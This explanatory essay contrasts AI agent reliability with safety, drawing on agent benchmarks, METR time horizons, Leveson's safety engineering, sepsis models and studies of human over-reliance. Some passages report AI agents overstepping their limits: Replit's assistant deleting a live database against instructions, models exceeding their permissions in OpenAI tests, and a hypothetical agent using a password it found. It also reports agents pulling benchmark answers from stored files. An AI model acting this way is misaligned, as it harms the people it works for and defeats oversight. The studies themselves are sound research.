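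The combined safety score is 1 minus the product of the frequency of violations and their average severity. An agent that commits a minor violation in 4% of tasks and one that commits the worst kind in 1% of tasks therefore both score 0.99. The researchers left safety out of the overall reliability score because an average can hide rare disasters, but this example suggests that their safety score has the same problem.

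### Why identical requests get different answers

A setting called temperature controls how randomly a language model chooses each token (a word or part of a word). At a temperature of zero, the model always chooses the most probable token, so the same request should produce the same answer every time. Rabanser and colleagues used a temperature of zero wherever they could, but the agents' runs still differed.

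The reported cause is rounding in the arithmetic. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. Suppose a computer keeps only three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the second 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

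A model performs billions of such additions. The provider's servers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests in a group can change how the hardware divides and orders the sums. Other users' requests can therefore slightly change the probabilities in an answer. This usually has no visible effect, but when two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny difference can reverse their order, and the rest of the answer then follows from a different word. If an agent's search query changes by one word, the agent may find different web pages and give a different answer.

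The variation in this experiment probably had sources besides arithmetic. Users cannot set the temperature of the six reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, so these models ran at their providers' default settings and may have sampled their outputs randomly. GAIA's agents also used the live web, which can change between runs.

Engineers can remove the arithmetical variation by forcing the hardware to add in the same order every time, though this usually slows the system. This would make an agent consistent without making it robust. A customer who wrote "Friday AM" instead of "Friday morning" could still get a different, wrong flight, and would get that same flight on every attempt.

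### How strong the evidence for a gap is

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge several limits. They used two benchmarks, each with one scaffold (the software that connects a model to its tools), and other tasks or scaffolds might give different results. Their safety scores depend on an AI judge. A temperature of zero may also make agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026), a review of the field, warns that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the mix of easy and hard tasks, and the judge. With only 26 airline tasks, each task accounts for nearly four percentage points of the score.

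Five runs per task is also a small sample for measuring consistency, because chance streaks of successes or failures raise the score. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task should score 0 but would average 0.2 over five runs. The erratic alarm would average 0.49 instead of 0.36.

The team corrected two other problems after the preprint of February 2026. Four readers spotted an error in the formula that gave a score of 0 to every task with mixed results, so an agent that succeeded in four runs out of five got 0 instead of 0.36. The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file stored alongside the task or from websites that had copied the benchmark, and it blocked access to both.

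A review of the preprint on PREreview questions the equal weighting of very different properties and the use of self-reported confidence, and asks whether the metrics are correlated with one another. The dashboard's scores suggest a related problem, because overall reliability is strongly correlated with accuracy. The correlation across the 15 agents is about 0.92, where 1 would mean that the two rise together in a straight line. The correlation with accuracy is 0.93 for predictability alone, 0.54 for consistency and 0.31 for robustness.

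Accuracy and predictability are partly linked by definition, because an agent that always claims 100% confidence gets a Brier-based predictability score equal to its accuracy. More accurate agents are therefore generally more reliable by this measure, and the claimed gap is between how fast accuracy and reliability improve. These rates are hard to compare because the scales differ. An agent can score 0.75 for predictability just by always reporting 50% confidence, but it has no similar shortcut to 75% accuracy. The individual results are better evidence of a gap than the overall score, particularly the weak discrimination and the fact that the newest models are no more reliable on GAIA than earlier ones.

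### Whether enough accuracy makes a system reliable

One objection to measuring reliability separately is that it may be redundant, because reliability should improve on its own as accuracy rises. An agent that is right 100% of the time is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim full confidence in every answer.

Rabanser and colleagues reply that this is true only as accuracy approaches 100%. At lower accuracy, two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways, as the steady and erratic alarms do. Rabanser and colleagues expect agents to keep falling short of perfect accuracy, because researchers design harder benchmarks as models improve.

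For consistency, the reply is too strong. Any given accuracy guarantees a minimum level of consistency, which an agent reaches when it has the same chance of success on every task. The minimum rises quickly:

| Accuracy | Lowest possible outcome consistency | Lowest possible pass^8 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.36 | 17% |
| 90% | 0.64 | 43% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 66% |
| 99% | 0.96 | 92% |
| 99.9% | 0.996 | 99% |

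An agent with 99% accuracy is therefore bound to be fairly consistent, even though it still makes mistakes. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan partly concede this in *New Paper*, a post about the preprint. They say that 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy would make reliability a non-issue for autonomous agents in high-stakes settings, but they doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach it.

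The reply is much stronger for the other dimensions. High accuracy on one wording of a task doesn't guarantee high accuracy on another, unless the test already includes the full variety of real requests. Accuracy also doesn't limit the harm done by the remaining errors. An agent that handles 1,000 tasks a day with 99.9% accuracy still fails about once a day, and that failure might be a misnamed folder or a deleted database. In one case the paper cites, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

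The dashboard's newest results are for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, so the evidence on later models is indirect. According to OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of using ordinary computer programs. If that score is treated as a success rate, outcome consistency could be as low as 0.20. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested these two leading models and four others on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research organisation. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. On work of this kind, current models are still well short of the accuracy at which the objection would apply.

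Another result from OpenAI suggests that developers can improve one kind of reliability much faster than accuracy. The company gave models difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they exceeded their permissions. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards used in the released product, did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Their scores on OSWorld 2.0 differed by only about seven percentage points. Interpreting the zero rate requires knowing the number of trials, since by the rule of three even 100 trials without a violation are compatible with a true rate of 3%.

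How much the gap between accuracy and reliability matters also depends on whether someone reviews the output. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant to someone who reviews its work, but unacceptable if nobody does.

### Task length at 50% and 80% success

Ord tested a constant failure rate using task lengths from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the group runs an agent about six times on each task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time skilled people take. Most of the tasks are in software. The agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 80%. Both horizons measure how long the tasks take people,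 and the agent itself usually works for much less time.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, but tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform* that its 80% horizon was only 25 minutes. A buyer who wanted four successes out of five would therefore have had to give GPT-5 tasks less than a fifth as long as those it completed half the time. If its failure rate per minute of human work had been constant, the 80% horizon would have been 44 minutes.

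This gap can also be expressed as a delay. METR finds that the 50% and 80% horizons follow very similar trends. METR (2026) estimates that the 50% horizon has doubled about every six and a half months since 2019, while Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about two and a half doublings longer than its 80% horizon. At these rates, it would take about 10 to 16 months after GPT-5 for the best models to reach 80% success on tasks of the length that GPT-5 completes with 50% success.

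An 80% horizon still measures accuracy, not consistency. An agent could reach 80% by completing the same 80% of tasks every time or by having an 80% chance on each task. METR's data on GPT-5 suggest a mixture. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. As the number of runs grows, its pass^k on these tasks would fall towards one-third and its pass@k would rise towards two-thirds. Many of its failures were on tasks it always failed, so more attempts would not have fixed them.

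METR does not publish a 99% horizon, which would interest a hospital or an airline more. Measuring one would require many more tasks, all of them very short. A few broken tasks could also distort the result, because one faulty answer key per hundred tasks would account for all the failures a 99% threshold allows.

The existing estimates are uncertain too. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculates that a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction but would hardly change the doubling time. An error that multiplied all human times by the same factor would scale the 50% and 80% horizons equally, leaving their ratio unchanged.

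A finding in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) affects the ratio more directly. Using 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, Fithian found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take 30 minutes. Over that range, a small change in an agent's success rate can greatly change its estimated horizon, so GPT-5's 25-minute horizon is probably less certain than it looks.

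Newer models' horizons are harder to estimate because those models complete most of the tasks. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 50% horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. METR warned in May 2026 that its measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), gives results from longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America, some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker at tasks that require judgment than at coding. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. No automated test can pick out the best of eight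 attempts at work like this, so someone has to judge each attempt or rely on the agent to get it right the first time.

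## Safety: why it is a different property from reliability

A system can do exactly what its makers asked, every time, and still hurt people if they asked for the wrong thing, while another can break down every week without hurting anyone.

### Definitions of safety and risk

ISO/IEC defines safety as not endangering people, property or the environment under defined conditions. A system can endanger people without injuring them, so Alarm A can be unsafe even if every patient it misses recovers.

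Taken literally, the definition is very strict, because almost every useful machine sometimes endangers someone. Engineers commonly use a looser definition, which *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues, 2026) gives as "freedom from unacceptable risk".

The simplest way to combine probability and severity into a single figure for risk is to multiply them. A fault with a 1 in 100 chance each year of injuring one person and a fault with a 1 in 100,000 chance each year of injuring 1,000 people both come to 0.01 expected injuries a year. Many people would still consider the second fault worse, so engineers often sort risks into categories, as Khlaaf does, or set a separate limit for disasters. People also have to decide which risks are acceptable, and a patient and a manufacturer may well disagree.

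Nancy Leveson, a professor of aeronautics and astronautics at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, puts less emphasis on probability. *Safety-III* (Leveson, 2026) defines safety as freedom from losses that the system's stakeholders find unacceptable. These can go well beyond injuries, and Leveson's lecture slides, *A True Sociotechnical Approach to Safety in Complex Systems*, include failed missions, damaged reputations and deliberate losses.

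The first two definitions are narrower than what many people mean by "AI safety". That phrase often covers misuse, such as using a chatbot to plan an attack on a power station, and misaligned goals, where a system pursues something its developers did not intend. Both can happen without a malfunction. ISO/IEC put deliberate attacks under security, but they define security as resistance to acts meant to damage the system itself, and the chatbot is not damaged. Its help with the attack would count against its safety only if the "defined conditions" included users with bad intentions.

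Companies that build the most capable models do consider such cases. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers risks to national security and large-scale risks to public safety, and the company assesses newly identified risks by severity and likelihood. This approach applies the engineers' concept of risk to a wider set of harms, but the likelihoods are much harder to estimate because a kind of attack that has never happened has no record of past failures.

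### Leveson's argument

In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) argues from three premises that high reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient for safety". She rejects the assumption, held by many engineers, that there will be no accidents if nothing fails.

People can judge reliability only against a requirement, so a system with no requirements could not fail, whatever it did. If a driver brakes too late to avoid the car in front, nobody would say the brakes failed, because they were never meant to stop a car in so short a distance.

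The second premise is that requirements can be dangerous or incomplete. Leveson's *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* lists three ways in which highly reliable software can be unsafe. The software may correctly implement a dangerous requirement, the requirements may omit something needed for safety, or the software may do something harmful that the requirements don't specify.

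NASA's Mars Polar Lander was probably lost because its software switched off the engines while it was still in the air. Its legs produced a brief false signal when they unfolded during the descent, as engineers expected, but the programmers had taken such a signal to mean that the craft had landed. According to Leveson, the legs and the software both met their requirements, but the designers had overlooked how the two would interact.

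The third premise is that safety belongs to a whole system in its surroundings. In Leveson's example, firing a gun in a desert with nobody around for hundreds of miles is both reliable and safe, but firing it in a crowded shopping mall is just as reliable and not safe. An engineer can examine a valve and estimate how often it will stick, but cannot tell from the valve alone whether the chemical plant around it is safe.

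The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* is a real example of this. It left Zeebrugge in 1987 with its bow doors open, flooded and capsized, and 193 people died. A few years earlier, a sister ship had crossed from Dover to Zeebrugge with its bow doors open and arrived without incident. According to Leveson, the accident report suggested that if the *Herald* had been moving more slowly and in deeper water, people on its car deck would probably have had time to notice the open doors and close them.

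If the premises hold, reliability is not sufficient for safety, because a system can perfectly meet a requirement that is dangerous or becomes dangerous somewhere else. It is not necessary either, because a system can fall short of its requirements without endangering anyone. Leveson adds that this applies to whole systems as well as their parts. For example, a chemical plant can reliably produce chemicals while releasing poisons into the air.

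Leveson overstates one detail of the argument by writing that safety depends on context while reliability does not. The usual definition of reliability includes "given conditions", and a gun that never jams indoors may jam in desert sand. Bystanders illustrate the distinction better, because their presence greatly affects whether the gun is safe to fire but not whether it works.

A reliability engineer could also try to make reliability include safety by adding safety to the requirements. If the chemical plant's specification forbids poisonous releases, each release is a failure, and a plant that never fails never releases poison. Leveson prefers to call such a rule a constraint on how the plant pursues its mission, but the difference is mostly in wording. The argument then depends on its second premise, that the people who write requirements cannot foresee every dangerous behaviour. This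 premise is convincing for a chemical plant or an AI agent, but much less so for a simple device such as a kettle.

### An accident in which every part worked

*White Paper on Approaches to Safety Engineering* (Leveson, 2003) describes an accident at a chemical reactor in England, which the chemical engineer Trevor Kletz had reported in 1982. A computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and of cooling water to a condenser, which removed heat from the reaction. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred anywhere in the plant, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm.

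One day the computer received a signal that a gearbox was low on oil. As programmed, it sounded the alarm and held the controls at their current settings. But it had just added catalyst and had only begun to increase the flow of cooling water, so the flow stayed low. The reactor overheated, and a relief valve opened and released the contents into the atmosphere.

The low oil in the gearbox led to the reactor overheating only because of the rule about freezing the controls, which would probably have been harmless at most other moments. With more reliable computers and valves, the same rule would still have frozen the controls. Leveson's remedy is to change the design so that the water valve has to open before the catalyst valve.

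The car industry has a standard for hazards of this type, ISO 21448, which covers the "safety of the intended functionality", or SOTIF. These hazards arise from the limits of a design or gaps in its specification when no component has failed. For example, a car's camera may be working perfectly and still not distinguish a white lorry from a bright sky. As Al-Refai and colleagues explain, the standard emphasises that developers should define the conditions a system is designed for, detect when it has left them, and then switch to a safe fallback.

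Alarm A's 40 missed infections belong in this category if all its parts are working. A technician who inspected the alarm after a missed infection would find nothing to repair. The hospital would need a better model, another kind of measurement, or a nurse who checks the patients the alarm tends to miss.

### Fail-safe design

Conversely, a system can fail often but do little harm. Suppose the hospital buys a robot cart to deliver linen, and the cart stops whenever its sensors cannot detect whether the way is clear. If it stops twenty times a day and half the linen arrives late, the cart is unreliable, but it may still be very safe because it never runs into anyone.

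Engineers call a system fail-safe if its failures leave it in a safe state. On many lorries, for example, air pressure holds a set of spring-loaded brakes open. If the air leaks out, the springs apply the brakes and the lorry stops.

IEC 61508, a general standard for electronic systems that perform safety functions, builds on this idea by separating safe failures from dangerous ones. For example, a valve should cut off the gas to the hospital's boiler when the pressure gets too high. If the valve closes when nothing is wrong, the building gets cold but the failure is safe, whereas sticking open is dangerous because the valve will not close when the pressure rises. The hospital could learn little about the risk of an explosion from a single failure rate that combined the two.

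Dangerous failures are often hidden, because nobody notices a stuck valve until someone tests it or the boiler needs it. If hidden failures occur at a constant low rate λ and the hospital tests the valve every *T* hours, a failure goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. The average probability that the valve will not work when needed is therefore about

λ*T*/2

If a boiler's safety valve has one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours and is tested once a year, the average chance that it won't work when needed is 4.4%. With monthly tests, the chance is 0.37%. The valve breaks just as often, but the boiler is about twelve times less likely to be unprotected.

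#### When stopping is dangerous

Fail-safe design requires a safe state that the system can enter when something fails. Leveson points out that a nuclear power plant can rely on shutting down as its main protection, but an aircraft can't always shut down its systems. At the English reactor, freezing the controls was itself dangerous.

Sometimes the safe state changes with the situation. The doors of an automated train must stay closed unless the train has stopped at a platform, but in an emergency they must open anywhere, so no single door position is safe every time the controls fail. Stopping is usually safe for the linen cart, but not in front of a fire exit during a fire.

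For the hospital alarm, silence is the dangerous state. If the feed from the thermometers breaks, a fail-safe alarm should call a nurse. A programmer used mainly to machines that should stop when something may be wrong could easily make the alarm go silent instead.

#### Microsoft's draft rule for AI models

Microsoft proposed something similar for AI in September 2026, when it released a draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct for its own models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the draft runs to 37 pages and should guide model development in 2027 and beyond. *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (THE Journal, 2026) reports that the code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules.

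Suppose an agent updating a hospital's records lacks permission to change one file, but finds an administrator's password in an old email. Under the draft code, it should not use the password and should report that it could not finish. A test that counted completed tasks would record a failure, even though the agent did what its developer wanted.

The rule has the same weakness as other fail-safe designs, because stopping can cause harm. An agent that stops halfway through the update may leave some records in the new format and some in the old, and a doctor might then miss an allergy. Developers would have to make sure the agent can undo its changes or hand over to a person in time.

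Rules can also be wrong, as in the reactor example. Leveson notes that human operators have often prevented accidents by ignoring a procedure that didn't fit the situation, which makes them unreliable but safe. Others, such as those at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, contributed to accidents by following their training. Microsoft's rule gives models no such discretion. That seems sensible while developers have little evidence about when a model's judgment is better than the rule, provided that a person can step in when the rule is wrong. The code is still a draft, and Microsoft is seeking feedback on it (Woollacott, 2026, *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*).

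### Weighing the alarm's errors by severity

Accuracy counts every error equally, but risk depends on how bad each error is. If the hospital considers a missed infection 100 times as bad as a false alarm, it can give each alarm system a harm score by adding 100 points for every missed infection and 1 for every false alarm.

Alarm A misses 40 of the 200 infected patients and sounds 490 false alarms, so it scores 4,490. Alarm B misses all 200 and scores 20,000, though it is more accurate than Alarm A. The erratic version of Alarm A has the best score of the three, 1,756, if the hospital runs it twice on each patient and responds when either run sounds the alarm. Used this way, it misses about 8 patients and sounds about 956 false alarms, which makes it the least accurate of the three, at 90.4%.

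The weight of 100 is a value judgment, not a measurement. The next table shows the scores for other weights, with the lowest score in each row in bold. The table includes an alarm that sounds for every patient, which is 2% accurate.

| Weight of a missed patient | Alarm A | Alarm B | Erratic version, run twice | Alarm that always sounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 530 | **200** | 964 | 9,800 |
| 10 | **890** | 2,000 | 1,036 | 9,800 |
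| 100 | 4,490 | 20,000 | **1,756** | 9,800 |
| 2,000 | 80,490 | 400,000 | 16,956 | **9,800** |

Each alarm is best at some weight. With a weight of 1, the score is the number of errors, so the ranking is the same as for accuracy. Alarm B is best until a missed patient counts for more than about 3 false alarms. Alarm A is then best up to a weight of about 15, the erratic version is best from there to about 1,100, and the alarm that always sounds is best above that. The hospital therefore doesn't need to know the exact weight. If its doctors agree that the weight is between 20 and 1,000, the erratic version is the best choice.

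The last row looks absurd because an alarm that always sounds gives the nurses no information, and they would soon ignore it. The score is calculated as if nurses respond to every alarm. This is also a problem for the erratic version, which sounds about 1,150 times a month compared with 650 for Alarm A. At a weight of 100, the erratic version loses its advantage if nurses ignore more than about one in seven of its correct alarms while still responding to all of Alarm A's. The hospital can only find out how many they ignore by observing the ward.

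### The reply from reliability engineers

Reliability engineers generally accept that the two properties differ, but many find Leveson's conclusion misleading in practice. Latino (2017), in *Is There a Direct Correlation Between Reliability & Safety?*, argues that a reliable plant is inherently safer than an unreliable one. It has fewer stops, restarts and surprises, so workers less often have to correct something in a hurry. Latino formerly headed a company that helps others investigate failures, so he has a commercial interest in the subject, but the mechanism is plausible.

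He also quotes Ron Moore, another reliability specialist, who has data from six companies. In each, injury rates fell as the plant achieved more of its potential output. Moore has also seen companies improve safety without making their plants more reliable, for instance by getting workers to wear protective equipment. But he found that these gains eventually levelled off and further progress required a more reliable process.

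Moore warns that the correlation may not be causal, since good management could improve both output and safety. Injury rates are also a poor guide to the risk of rare disasters, because cuts and falls are far more common than explosions. And Moore defines reliability as a plant's ability to deliver its product in a timely, cost-effective and safe way, so it is not surprising that reliable plants are safer. After looking through Leveson's chapter, he agreed that safety and reliability are different properties and that a system can have either one without the other.

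Leveson, too, concedes that reliability engineering can increase safety in fairly simple electromechanical systems, where most accidents come from broken parts. The disagreement is therefore mainly about which systems resemble those. In a factory with pumps and conveyor belts, many injuries begin with a breakdown. But Leveson holds that in systems that depend heavily on software, most software-related accidents begin with flawed requirements.

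The engineers' case is strongest for equipment meant to prevent harm when something else goes wrong, such as the valve on the hospital's boiler. If the pressure gets too high twice a year and the valve has a 4.4% chance of not closing, the hospital can expect a dangerous overpressure about once in 11 years. Monthly tests reduce that chance to 0.37%, and the expected frequency to about once in 137 years. The risk falls in proportion to the valve's probability of failure on demand, so for this function, more reliability is more safety. The same is true of an aircraft's flight controls, which have to keep working because the aircraft cannot stop in the air.

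The claim that reliability is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for safety therefore needs a qualification. Safety does not require high reliability in general, but where people's lives depend on a particular function, that function has to be reliable. Leveson is still right that reliability is not sufficient. If an engineer has set the boiler's valve to close at too high a pressure, the valve may close at that pressure every time and the boiler will still burst.

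The usual ways of making a safety function more reliable also have limits. One such way is redundancy, which means adding spare parts in case the first ones fail. *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Dulac, Marais and Leveson, 2011) accepts that redundancy can work in simple systems, but it protects only against independent failures. The paper describes an airliner that lost oil pressure in all three engines at once because mechanics had left the same seals off each of them. Extra safety equipment can also cause an accident. At the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan in 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added as a safety feature broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

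## Whether more accurate and reliable AI is safer AI

Leveson's argument shows that a reliable system can be dangerous, but not how often this happens. Whether AI systems become safer as they become more accurate and reliable is an empirical question, and the answer depends on how the harm happens. Fewer errors may mean fewer accidents, but people may also check a system less once it rarely errs. Training that makes models more capable may not make them safer in other ways, and a system with the wrong aim may do more damage if it pursues that aim reliably.

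### Fewer errors and fewer harms: the Epic sepsis model

In 2018 Epic Systems, a US company that makes patient-record software, released a real counterpart to the hospital alarm, a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis. Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment can save lives. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, a 2021 independent test led by Andrew Wong of the University of Michigan Medical School, covered 38,455 hospital stays, 7% of which involved sepsis. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient without it, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. A later review, *Physiological Data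 Integration and Predictive Modeling in Intensive Care*, reports that the model's sensitivity in this test was 33% and its precision was 12%. The model therefore caught about 900 of 2,700 cases and wrongly flagged roughly 6,500 other patients.

MedCity News (2021) misread the AUC when it reported that the model classified patients correctly only 63% of the time. The model's accuracy was nearly 80%, but a model that never raised an alert would have been 93% accurate. Wong made a more useful criticism when he told MedCity News that the model raised alerts often but added very little to what clinicians were already doing.

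Epic had reported much better results. A member of the University of Michigan team said in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis by billing codes, which the team considered imprecise. The model also used antibiotic orders as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor already suspected an infection. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside tests of the model with AUCs ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83.

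Epic released a second version in 2022. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems. For the last two rows of the table, they set each version's threshold to catch 60% of sepsis cases.

| Measure, range across the four systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
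|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Precision | 7–14% | 13–26% |
| Patients flagged for each case found | 7–14 | 4–8 |

Version 2 did better at every health system, but each had first adjusted it to its own past patients, and its performance still varied widely between them. Catching 60% of cases required a risk-score threshold of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, so Michigan would miss more patients if it used Emory's threshold. During a patient's first hour, Version 2 also gives no usable score until a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded 30% of Michigan's sepsis cases. With those cases included, the model caught about 42% of Michigan's sepsis cases, not 60%.

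These results show better prediction, but the study did not measure whether fewer patients died. An alert prevents harm only if it arrives before staff have recognised the sepsis, somebody acts on it, and earlier treatment helps. The timing looks promising, because version 2's correct alerts typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis, depending on the health system. Getting staff to act may be harder, because they would get 21 to 35 alerts for each case that develops within the next 12 hours. The study also leaves out patients whose sepsis nobody treated, because its definition of a case requires antibiotics and a laboratory culture.

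The evidence that fewer errors mean fewer harms is stronger for systems whose errors injure people directly. Waymo's taxis, for example, have had 82% fewer injury crashes than the human benchmark. A car's better driving can prevent an injury without a nurse or doctor having to respond correctly.

### People check less as a system errs less

Many other systems rely on a person to catch their mistakes. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) gives a simple model of this arrangement, in which a result is wrong only if the AI makes an error and the person misses it. If the AI's error rate is *p* and the person catches a share *q* of its errors, the share of results that are wrong is

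*p* × (1 − *q*)

Suppose the hospital's software drafts 10,000 prescriptions a month and a pharmacist checks each one.

| Software's error rate | Share of errors the pharmacist catches | Wrong prescriptions that reach patients |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 200 |
| 4% | 80% | 80 |
| 4% | 40% | 240 |
| 2% | 0% | 200 |
| 1% | 0% | 100 |

An upgrade that cuts the software's error rate from 10% to 4% should reduce the number of wrong prescriptions that reach patients from 200 to 80. But if the pharmacist comes to trust the software and catches only 40% of its errors, the number rises to 240. This effect has a limit, because once the software errs on fewer than 2% of prescriptions, patients are better off than before the upgrade even if nobody checks its output.

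#### Experiments on over-reliance

People often miss an AI system's errors. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 doctors and final-year medical students to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI. They told the participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in tests, but its advice was right for 90% of the first ten recordings, then 60%, then 50%, and none of the last ten. The participants' own accuracy fell from 81% to 58%. Afterwards, only one in eight said, without prompting, that the AI had got worse.

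Half the participants had to record their own judgment before they saw the AI's advice. This is a common proposal for keeping people alert, but it did not improve their results overall. When the AI was 90% accurate, people who used its advice did worse than the AI would have done alone.

Wrong AI suggestions can badly mislead even experts. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review, describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82% and 46% correctly.

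How often people accept AI mistakes depends on the people and the task. In an aircraft identification task in *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed wrong AI advice in 9.0% of cases, and cadets at the US Military Academy did so in 3.9%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI's mistake when the correction took extra effort. AI advice can also make people less willing to admit they don't know. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes research in which access to AI advice cut the share of "I don't know" answers from 44% to 3%. Accuracy fell from 27% to 9% because people trusted wrong answers.

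The prescription example assumes that people check less as an AI's errors become rarer, but none of these experiments tests that. Schlicker and colleagues made their AI worse rather than better. The closest evidence is an online fact-checking experiment in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026). People made less effort when the AI was confident, but they gave its predictions too little weight, largely because they were overconfident in their own judgment.

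There are still good reasons to expect people to check AI less carefully as it becomes more accurate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors disproportionately miss rare targets. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that rewarding careful checking also becomes expensive for employers who pay only for accurate results. Suppose a thorough check costs the pharmacist £1 worth of effort and catches every error. If the software errs once in ten prescriptions, a £10 bonus for each correct prescription makes the check worthwhile, but if it errs once in 10,000, the bonus has to be £10,000. The hospital could instead plant known errors and reward the pharmacist for finding them.

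#### Whether over-reliance cancels the benefit

More reliable aids usually improve people's results despite over-reliance. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites evidence that people make more accurate decisions with highly reliable automation, and that automation may do more harm than good when its reliability is below about 70–75%. *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence* reports an experiment in which participants performed better when the automation was more reliable.

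The mammogram figures help explain this. If inexperienced radiologists kept the same habits and the AI's suggestions became right 95% of the time instead of 70%, the radiologists' accuracy would rise from 62% to 77%. Even if they then failed to catch any of the AI's errors, they would still score 76%. The drop is small because they caught few of those errors to begin with. A more accurate AI is therefore more likely to make results worse where people currently catch most errors, like the pharmacist who catches 80% of them.

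It also matters whether people know how good the system is. *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration* (Qi and Wang, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which a better AI always improves the joint result if people judge its ability correctly, but can make it worse over some range if they overrate the AI. The hospital should therefore tell its staff the error rate measured on its own wards, which may be much higher than the sales brochure's.

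Greater use can also cancel the safety benefit of better accuracy. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications to a review agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals then rise by 50%.

### When safety scores follow capability

Developers often make models more accurate by making them more capable in general. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) investigated whether other safety properties improve at the same time. They used principal component analysis to combine 26 chat models' scores on twelve tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, the weighted combination on which the models differed most. This score accounted for 71% of the variation in the test scores. They then correlated the models' ranking on this score with their ranking on each safety benchmark. A correlation of 100% means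 the same order and −100% the reverse. They adjusted every benchmark so that a higher score meant a safer model.

| What a high score means | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognises everyday ethical considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoids common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Gives replies that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treats demographic groups alike in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
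| States confidence that matches its accuracy | RMS calibration error | 20% |
| Resists human-written prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Does not simply repeat the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Scores on about half the benchmarks correlated closely with capability. Ren and colleagues use "safetywashing" to mean presenting general capability improvements as safety progress. They also found a 96% correlation between the Brier score and accuracy, similar to the pattern on the agent reliability dashboard.

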